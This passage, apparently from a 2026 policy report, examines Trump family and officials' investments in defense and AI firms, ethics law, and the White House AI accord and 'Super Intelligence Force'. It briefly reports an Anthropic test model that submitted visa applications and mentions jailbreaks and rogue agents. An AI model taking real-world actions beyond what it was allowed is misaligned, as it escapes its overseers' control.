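| Vulcan Elements | 1789 Capital invested in August 2025 | Rare-earth magnets | None | $620 million conditional loan, November 2025 |

Eric Trump has also invested in Xtend, an Israeli drone maker with US government contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli Drone CEO Wants Warfare Modelled on 'Ender's Game'* (2026).

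### Drone motors and drones

Unusual Machines, a small Florida company, put Trump Jr. on its advisory board in November 2024, though he had no notable experience with drones or military contracting. It gave him 200,000 shares that year, according to Popular Information's *Trump Jr.-backed startup receives $620 million Pentagon loan*. The Intercept (2025) later found securities filings that listed 331,580 shares in his name, more than anyone except two executives. At about $10 each, they were worth roughly $3.3 million.

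The company had never won a government contract before he joined. In October 2025 the Army ordered 3,500 motors and indicated it planned to order another 20,000 components in 2026. The motors turn propellers and contain no AI, though the finished drones may use it. In May 2026 the company's shares rose 50% on reports that the administration might lend it money or buy a stake.

Powerus is closer to an AI business. It lists "autonomous systems innovation" among its aims (Bruggeman, 2026, *Trump sons investing in domestic drone production businesses*). On March 9, 2026, it agreed to merge with Aureus Greenway, a golf-course operator in which both sons held stakes (IBTimes UK, *Trump Sons Invested Millions In Drone Firm After US Ban*). Unusual Machines also invested in Powerus, which is one of its customers, Truthout noted. Trump Jr. can therefore gain from a Powerus contract both as an investor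 in the company and as an investor in its supplier.

The Air Force placed its first order with Powerus about a month after the company named the Trumps as investors. In July it awarded the company up to $90 million for drones that keep hostile aircraft out of an area. A Powerus spokesperson said procurement is based on merit and nobody would risk a career to buy equipment that doesn't work. That is a good reason to believe the drones work, but it doesn't rule out favoritism among suppliers with working drones.

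At least one award came from an open contest. A startup backed by the Trump family was among the winners in a Pentagon program with $300 million in contracts, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*. Most entrants had earlier failed to build a drone without Chinese parts. Such a strict technical requirement leaves officials less room to favor a friend than a private negotiation does.

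### Hadrian's automated factories

Hadrian uses AI and robots in its factories to make precision parts for weapons and aircraft. The parts themselves are ordinary hardware. In March 2026 the Army committed an initial $39.2 million to Hadrian, and the Navy awarded it $900 million for factories to speed up submarine production. That summer, 1789 Capital was a major investor in a funding round that valued Hadrian at $7.87 billion.

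By November, the Pentagon was considering a much larger deal, a $15 billion loan to the company to build a dozen factories, as Faturechi and Davis (2026) reported for ProPublica in *A Startup Tied to Donald Trump Jr*. The loan would be almost twice the company's value. Pentagon staff doubted that Hadrian could hire and expand fast enough, according to *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation* (2026). Former defense officials also thought the deal's size and structure might conflict with long-standing guidance on protecting taxpayers' money (Kimmins (2026), in *Pentagon Plots Jaw-Dropping Deal for Don Jr.-Backed Firm*).

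The Pentagon disputed the amount and said the talks were at an early stage. Hadrian replied that the loan would involve a consortium of manufacturers (Faisal, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Historic $15 Billion Loan to AI Defense Startup Hadrian*). A consortium would make the sum less extraordinary, but officials would still have to explain why they chose a company with such a short record.

### A loan the White House asked for

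The best evidence of political intervention concerns Vulcan Elements, which has nothing to do with AI. It makes rare-earth magnets, which drones, missiles and satellites need. 1789 Capital invested in the company in August 2025. In November the Pentagon announced a conditional $620 million loan to Vulcan, which then had fewer than 50 employees.

The request came from Peter Navarro, a White House adviser and a friend of Trump Jr., according to interviews and Defense Department records that ProPublica reviewed. The Pentagon was considering dozens of companies, and an official said Vulcan's was the only deal a top presidential aide had started. Staff usually vet a company for many months but finished this loan in weeks. Estimates of Vulcan's value rose from about $200 million around the time of 1789's investment to about $2 billion after the announcement.

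The loan came from the Office of Strategic Capital, which the Biden administration created to reduce the military's dependence on China. Under Biden, any company could apply, and the process was slow. Trump's administration raised the office's lending authority from about $1 billion to $200 billion and brought in Wall Street executives, who relied more on their own networks to find companies. This probably made the office faster, but it also made connections to those executives more valuable.

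There was a serious case for a magnet loan. China produced the world's entire supply of samarium, a metal in the magnets that help guide Tomahawk missiles, and in 2025 it restricted exports of some rare earths. Navarro had long talked publicly about this danger and may have pushed for the loan because of it. Trump Jr.'s spokesperson said Trump Jr. had not discussed Vulcan with Navarro, and 1789 Capital said it had played no role. But worries about China better explain why the Pentagon wanted magnets than why it had to lend to Vulcan so quickly.

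### What the ethics rules cover

Section 208 of the federal criminal code is the main conflict-of-interest statute for the executive branch. It bars officials from taking a substantial part in a specific matter, such as a contract or a loan, that would affect their own finances or those of their spouse, minor children, business partners or outside employer. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if willful. Officials can comply by selling the conflicting investment, staying out of the matter or getting a waiver.

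The statute does not apply to the president. The Justice Department took that view in 1974, and in 1989 Congress exempted the president, the vice president, members of Congress and federal judges by law. The usual reason is that nobody can take over a president's constitutional duty to sign bills or command the military, whereas a Commerce Department official can hand a file to a colleague. Presidents also affect almost every industry, so a wealthy president would have to step aside constantly. Presidents must still disclose their finances to the public, and the law mostly leaves any response to Congress and voters.

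Section 208 covers the financial interests of an official's minor children but not adult ones, so even an ordinary official would not violate it by steering a contract to an adult son's company. Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg, for example, gave up his stake in Cerberus, the private equity firm he founded, but reserved the right to transfer it to trusts for his adult children, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Cerberus owns companies with Pentagon contracts.

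An ethics regulation covers some of what the statute misses. Under it, officials should generally stay out of a matter if a close relative is a party to it and a reasonable person would question their impartiality. But the regulation doesn't bind the president, and a Pentagon official who approves a loan to a company backed by the president's son is not dealing with the official's own relative.

The rule could apply to Navarro, because it also covers other relationships that raise doubts. Another regulation forbids officials from using their position for a friend's private gain. Officials who break either rule can be disciplined, up to dismissal, and a White House adviser answers to the president. In June 2026 the watchdog group CREW (2026) asked the White House Counsel's Office and the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether officials had given Vulcan preferential treatment.

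As private citizens, Trump Jr. and Eric Trump are allowed to own shares in defense contractors and to ask officials to help those companies. The Post found no evidence that either had sought such help improperly. Paying an official for a contract would still be a crime, and trading on an official's tip about an unannounced award could be illegal. The senators who wrote to the inspector general quoted Trump as saying that his children "have inside information" in "almost anything they do". The remark is too vague to prove that anyone traded on inside information, but it is a reason to investigate.

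In 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee considered barring the Office of Strategic Capital from buying equity in companies in which the president's family holds a stake. Under such a ban, the Pentagon could still give those companies loans or ordinary contracts, which are what most of the sons' companies have received.

### Officials with AI investments

The officials' investments are more closely tied to AI policy than the sons' drone and magnet businesses. As the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks helped shape the light-touch approach to AI and the campaign against state AI laws. He stopped investing in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in companies with some involvement in AI. The administration gave him ethics waivers, which the ethics expert Kathleen Clark called "basically carte blanche" to influence AI policy that might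 affect his personal finances (Alabama Public Radio (2025)).

Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers, according to Michigan Public (2025). Both sides have a point, since he gave up substantial investments but also kept substantial ones. Sacks had accused Anthropic of frightening people about AI for profit, and his critics could accuse him of playing down its risks for the same reason. A financial interest alone would not prove either accusation.

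Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversaw the Pentagon's AI work, owned between $500,000 and $1 million of xAI stock when the Pentagon added the company in July 2025 to a group of AI suppliers that could each earn up to $200 million. He later sold the shares under an order from the Office of Government Ethics, making a profit that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office put at $24 million.

Michael also wrote the memo that justified one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, an xAI competitor, so an investigator would want to know when he sold. But Judge Rita Lin, who examined his conduct in detail, did not attribute the decision to anyone's investments.

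Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department controls chip exports and sent Anthropic the June letter. His family has significant investments in data centers, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), which asked for an investigation into whether he was promoting projects that would enrich his relatives. His relatives could gain a lot if the public came to see opposition to data centers as a conspiracy, as Trump described it, but that doesn't show that Lutnick had anything to do with the posts.

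Accounts tied to Trump bought up to $1 million of Nvidia stock on January 6, 2026, a week before the Commerce Department changed its rules on chip exports, according to Cryptonewz's *Eric Trump Pushes Back at Warren Over Nvidia Stake*. Eric Trump denied that his father chooses individual stocks and said large financial institutions manage the family's assets in a blind trust. Trump had announced the chip sales to China a month before the purchase, so the buyer didn't need secret information to anticipate them. But any other official with such a stake would have had to sell it, get a waiver or stay out of the decision.

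### The accusation and the denials

Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat due to chair the House Judiciary Committee from January 2027, made the most pointed accusation in an August 2026 letter to 1789 Capital. Raskin (2026) wrote that the firm had an "uncanny ability to identify companies" about to receive federal money or benefit from changes in policy and regulation. He put its return at roughly 200%, ten times the average for similar funds that started in 2023.

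Those returns are suspicious but not conclusive, because a fund that invested early in SpaceX and Anduril would have done very well without White House help. Clark said of the drone contracts that officials "will feel pressure to use contract awards to enrich the president's family" (*Drone Maker Partly Owned by Trump Sons Bids for Pentagon Contracts*). An official could respond to that pressure without ever speaking to the sons, so her argument could hold even if their denials are true.

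The White House said there were "no conflicts of interest" and called the criticism a tired Democratic narrative. The Pentagon said no company gets preferential treatment. A Trump Organization spokesperson described the brothers as "passive, minority investors" with no involvement in the companies' strategic decisions. That description is hard to reconcile with their roles at two of the companies. Trump Jr. advises Unusual Machines, and Eric Trump said Foundation had named him its chief strategy adviser. Eric Trump also promoted Foundation's $24 million in contracts on Fox News.

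The timing of the contracts is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten of the 15 companies did business with the government before the brothers invested, and eight had contracts under Biden, according to Il Foglio's *The defence makes the Trumps rich* (2026). PsiQuantum, a quantum computing company, had worked with an Air Force laboratory since 2022, three years before 1789 Capital invested. A defense fund will naturally pick companies that are about to win contracts, and the Pentagon was spending more on small drones anyway.

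Five companies won their first contracts after the brothers invested. The group's government business, excluding SpaceX and Anduril, more than tripled compared with the period before Trump's second term. A fair test of whether the family connection helped would compare these companies with similar start-ups that had no Trump investors. If those start-ups grew just as fast, the connection probably made little difference.

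### Would the proposed AI rules affect these companies?

The rules under debate in September 2026 were for developers of frontier models. California's act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill apply only above a very high computing threshold, and California's main duties also depend on revenue. A company that makes motors or magnets would fall far below the computing threshold. Foundation's robots depend on AI, but its $24 million in contracts would cover only a small part of the cost of training a frontier model.

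Anduril is large enough to meet a revenue threshold, but it sells weapons that use AI and does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most capable general model. Hadrian could run its factories with another company's model, and the duties would then fall on that company. A slowdown might delay better software for both Anduril and Hadrian, but their competitors would face the same delay.

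A law that restricted autonomous weapons would matter much more to Anduril, Powerus and Foundation. Neither the leading bills on frontier models nor Amodei's plan restricted the military's own weapons.

xAI is the important exception. 1789 Capital got a rare chance to invest directly in the company in early 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Donald Trump Jr.’s Big Plans to Monetize MAGA Take Shape at 1789* (2025). xAI develops frontier models, so evaluators, mandatory tests or a speed limit could all cost it money. But Musk, its founder, publicly agreed with Amodei that AI was moving too fast. If Trump rejected the rules to protect xAI, he was protecting it from something its own founder had endorsed.

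An AI slowdown could also indirectly hurt two other 1789 Capital holdings. The fund has backed Cerebras, which designs AI chips and might sell fewer of them if developers trained new models more slowly. It also owns part of the AI company Perplexity, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). Nvidia's fall on September 14 showed that anyone who owns a lot of technology shares has some reason to dislike talk of a slowdown. Millions of Americans with retirement accounts have the same interest on a smaller scale.

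The drone companies benefit from strict rules. The administration banned imports of Chinese drones, which removed the companies' cheapest competitors, and the Pentagon set aside $1.1 billion to expand American production of armed drones. A president who wanted to enrich these companies would restrict imports and spend heavily on defense. Trump did both, and he could have done so while signing every frontier AI bill in Congress.

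### Which came first

The timing also makes it unlikely that the sons' defense investments caused the light-touch policy. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. 1789 Capital invested in Anduril that June and in Vulcan that August, and the sons' stake in Powerus became public in March 2026. The investments could have given Trump a reason to keep the policy, but he already had others, including his argument about China and his general dislike of regulation.

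Raskin suspects that the fund profits from knowing what the government will do, which would be a serious abuse even if no investment changed a policy. The Vulcan loan fits the broader concern about favoritism, since a White House adviser intervened for a company linked to his friend, but it doesn't explain why Trump opposes testing frontier models.

No public evidence connects any of the sons' defense deals to the September posts or to the decision to reject new AI rules. The case for a connection is somewhat stronger for Sacks and Michael, who worked directly on AI while they or their firms held AI investments. This shows that they had an opportunity to benefit, but it does not prove that they acted for that reason.

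More evidence may come out in 2027. On November 23, Raskin requested documents from Hadrian, the e-cigarette maker Juul, the betting platform Polymarket and the online gun seller GrabAGun, and as committee chairman he will be able to seek subpoenas. None of the four companies develops frontier models, so the documents are more likely to show how companies with Trump investors deal with the government than why Trump rejected limits on AI.

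## From the posts to the "Super Intelligence Force"

Senior officials had been discussing possible AI guardrails for months when Trump called the danger a hoax. By early December he had signed a voluntary accord with AI companies, set up a task force and softened some of his language, but developers had no new federal safety duties.

### Reports of a divided White House

Raw Story's *Trump secretly urged to hold primetime address on 'imminent threat to humanity'* (2026) reported at 9:18 a.m. on September 14, forty minutes before Trump's morning post, that aides were pressing him to change course on AI. Its only source was a thread on X by the journalist David Shuster. He wrote that aides wanted Trump to go on national television within 72 hours, call parts of the AI race an "imminent threat to humanity" and announce rules pausing whatever the companies wanted paused.

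Shuster did not name the aides, and no other outlet had confirmed his claim. An hour later, another Raw Story article repeated the claim with the word "reportedly" and a link to the first, so both articles rely on one journalist's anonymous sources.

The division is better documented. In May, two senior White House officials told Politico anonymously that senior staff had split into three camps, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). David Sacks and his allies wanted light regulation to help American companies compete with China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's camp wanted greater barriers around models like Claude Mythos because it feared China could get hold of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, also wanted little regulation but wanted companies to volunteer an early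 look at their models, according to Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*.

Public events fit this account, though anonymous officials may exaggerate a quarrel to help their own side. On May 21 Trump abandoned an executive order similar to what Bessent and Wiles wanted, reportedly after Sacks phoned him. Twelve days later he signed the June order, which set up voluntary access.

The argument continued into September. Two weeks before Trump's posts, Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that officials were debating an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Sacks opposed a new regulator on the record, telling G20 ministers that "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI. On September 17, Hindustan Times' *Inside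 the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had been meeting almost daily in recent months to plan potential guardrails.

Some of Trump's senior officials wanted more oversight than he endorsed on September 14. The evidence that they had a speech ready or wanted to pause AI development is much weaker.

### The accord of September 29

Fifteen days after the posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI executives including Amodei, Musk, Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Google's Sundar Pichai. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Companies promise to have robust internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to check that they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

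The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the executives for "tremendous self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking, or had already committed to, some of the promised steps.

An audit of controls is also weak because the auditor checks whether the controls work, but the company designs them. If a company's policy is to test its agents for an hour before giving them internet access, it could pass the audit by doing that, even if an hour is far too short.

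The accord provides for outside assessors, the part of Amodei's plan that is least burdensome for the companies, but sets no limit on the pace of development. Amodei signed it and called it "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, a research center at Harvard, told the AP that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

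One sentence in the accord departs from the September 14 posts by accepting that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps" in law. It commits nobody to anything, but two weeks earlier Trump had seen no need for new laws. On the day he signed the accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. He also ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.

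### What the Super Intelligence Force is

Trump had said at the signing that he would choose someone to oversee the accord. On October 4, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton chaired the SEC in Trump's first term, so he knows the FINRA model well, but there is no sign that he wants to copy it for AI.

The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Michael wrote the memo calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

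Trump announced the task force in a social media post, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Press accounts of the announcement and of the charter that followed do not mention a statute or an executive order. A president doesn't need either to make his own officials work together. But a group formed this way has no power of its own to fine a company, demand its documents or block a model, so it has to rely on its members' agencies. Ferguson's commission, for example, can order companies to answer questions about their business practices.

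The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. That started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, which ends around February 12, 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, described the division of work:

- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord.
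- Michael is building a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.
- The president's council of science and technology advisers will write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) was the first to report the announcement, which also described plans to engage with frontier developers. According to the White House, attendees did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

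Sacks, the best-known opponent of a new AI regulator, co-chairs the council that will write the risk report. His role doesn't determine the report's conclusions, and other members may disagree with him. The report will cover the control of models, which is close to the fear that Trump had called a hoax a month earlier.

The leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The first case they took up involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. They announced no penalty for late reports and cited no law that requires reports.

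By mid-October, the task force had produced a charter, a warning, a plan for a reporting system and a request for a report. The reporting system may be the most useful, because officials can't respond to an incident they haven't heard about. But a company that reports voluntarily can also decide what counts as an incident.

The task force was supposed to report to Trump and Wiles, but Wiles then left her post. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* described her as the undisputed manager of AI policy over the previous eight months. Her departure left the task force without the official who had coordinated the agencies it depends on.

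### Testing under White House supervision

The Commerce Department's center for testing frontier models also took a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published on November 8. The center is supposed to be an independent division of the department, so the change raised concerns.

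One practical argument for the change is that the White House needs test results quickly if it decides how to respond to a dangerous model. But this administration has fought one of the developers whose models the center tests. A tester who reports to political staff may feel pressure to be hard on a company that staff dislike or easy on one they favor. The informal reporting line also makes it difficult for Congress or the public to find out who gave which instruction.

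The framework for the tests remained secret. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the process were confidential. The White House had finished the framework by early September, according to Axios, but did not publish it. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

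Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it and might give attackers ideas. But the administration could keep the test questions secret and still publish which companies take part, how long a review lasts and how a company can object to the result.

### Trump's November statements

In early November, Trump told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

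Both statements are milder than the posts because they accept that AI has bad elements to manage, whereas the posts dismissed all its dangers as a hoax. Trump had said much the same to reporters in Ireland on September 13, the day before the posts. The November remarks are therefore partly a return to his earlier position, and the September 14 posts are the exception.

The two November statements can also both be true of the same policy. Trump did not tell Reuters whether by guardrails he meant laws, company practices or safeguards in models. If he meant audits that companies arrange for themselves, he could welcome guardrails and oppose robust regulation without contradicting himself. If he meant laws, requiring companies to report incidents or undergo an audit would easily meet his condition, since neither slows a company down much.

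### What a developer had to do

The table compares a frontier developer's legal duties on the day of the posts with those in early December. It leaves out general laws, such as those on fraud and data breaches, which applied throughout.

| Subject | September 14, 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | No federal duty | No federal duty |
| Government access before release | Voluntary under the June order | Voluntary under the June order |
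| Outside audits | No federal duty | No federal duty, but signatories of the accord have promised them |
| Reporting AI incidents to federal officials | No general duty | No general duty, but the task force demands prompt reports |
| Export license | Required if the Commerce Department imposes one | Required if the Commerce Department imposes one |
| State law | Publish a safety framework and report certain serious incidents, under California's act | The same |

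In December, a company about to release an unsafe hacking model still had no federal duty to warn the government. If the company had signed the accord, a committee of its board was supposed to see a report on whether its controls were working, and Clayton would expect a phone call, but the board could still approve the release.

The promises may have slightly increased the companies' legal risk, because a company that publicly promises outside audits and then doesn't have them could face a deception claim from Ferguson's commission. But the accord is short and vague, and the commission would need to show that the broken promise mattered to customers. A company can also avoid this risk by not signing.

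The government's practical power grew more than the companies' duties did. Since the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic in late September, developers have known that Michael's department can shut a supplier out of military work and win in court, so many will probably comply with his requests for incident reports. This makes the policy change somewhat larger than it looks from the table, but the change depends on the officials in charge, whose successors could drop the reporting system without repealing anything.

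So the tone changed, though not steadily, and officials dealt with AI companies a little differently. Trump had refused to add to the law on September 14, and it stayed the same.

### Explanations for the softer tone

Public opinion is the best-supported explanation. Rugaber and colleagues wrote that the September 29 meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and it took place five weeks before the midterm elections. Few voters approved of Trump's handling of AI. The executives also agreed to give more support to schools near data centers or take steps to reduce energy costs, which suggests that rogue agents were not the only concern. But this evidence is based on timing, and Trump did not say that polls had changed his mind. He has also held on to unpopular positions before.

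Other accounts emphasize fear inside the government. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions who said the preview of Anthropic's Mythos had caused days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials. Basu described the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Such fear would explain why officials had been planning guardrails for months, but it explains less well why Trump became more receptive in late September, because the Mythos preview and the attack on Hugging Face both came well before he called the danger a hoax.

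The balance among his advisers may also have mattered. The accord and the task force closely resemble what Bessent and Wiles reportedly wanted in May, with companies volunteering information and the government imposing few rules. But Sacks also welcomed the accord, so it is hard to call it a defeat for his camp, and it may have appealed to Trump because nobody in the White House had to lose.

The companies also made it easier for Trump to present himself as having dealt with AI safety while continuing to reject the laws that Amodei wanted. Two weeks after he accused the industry's leaders of asking for their own ruin, some of them signed a page of promises that would not ruin their companies.
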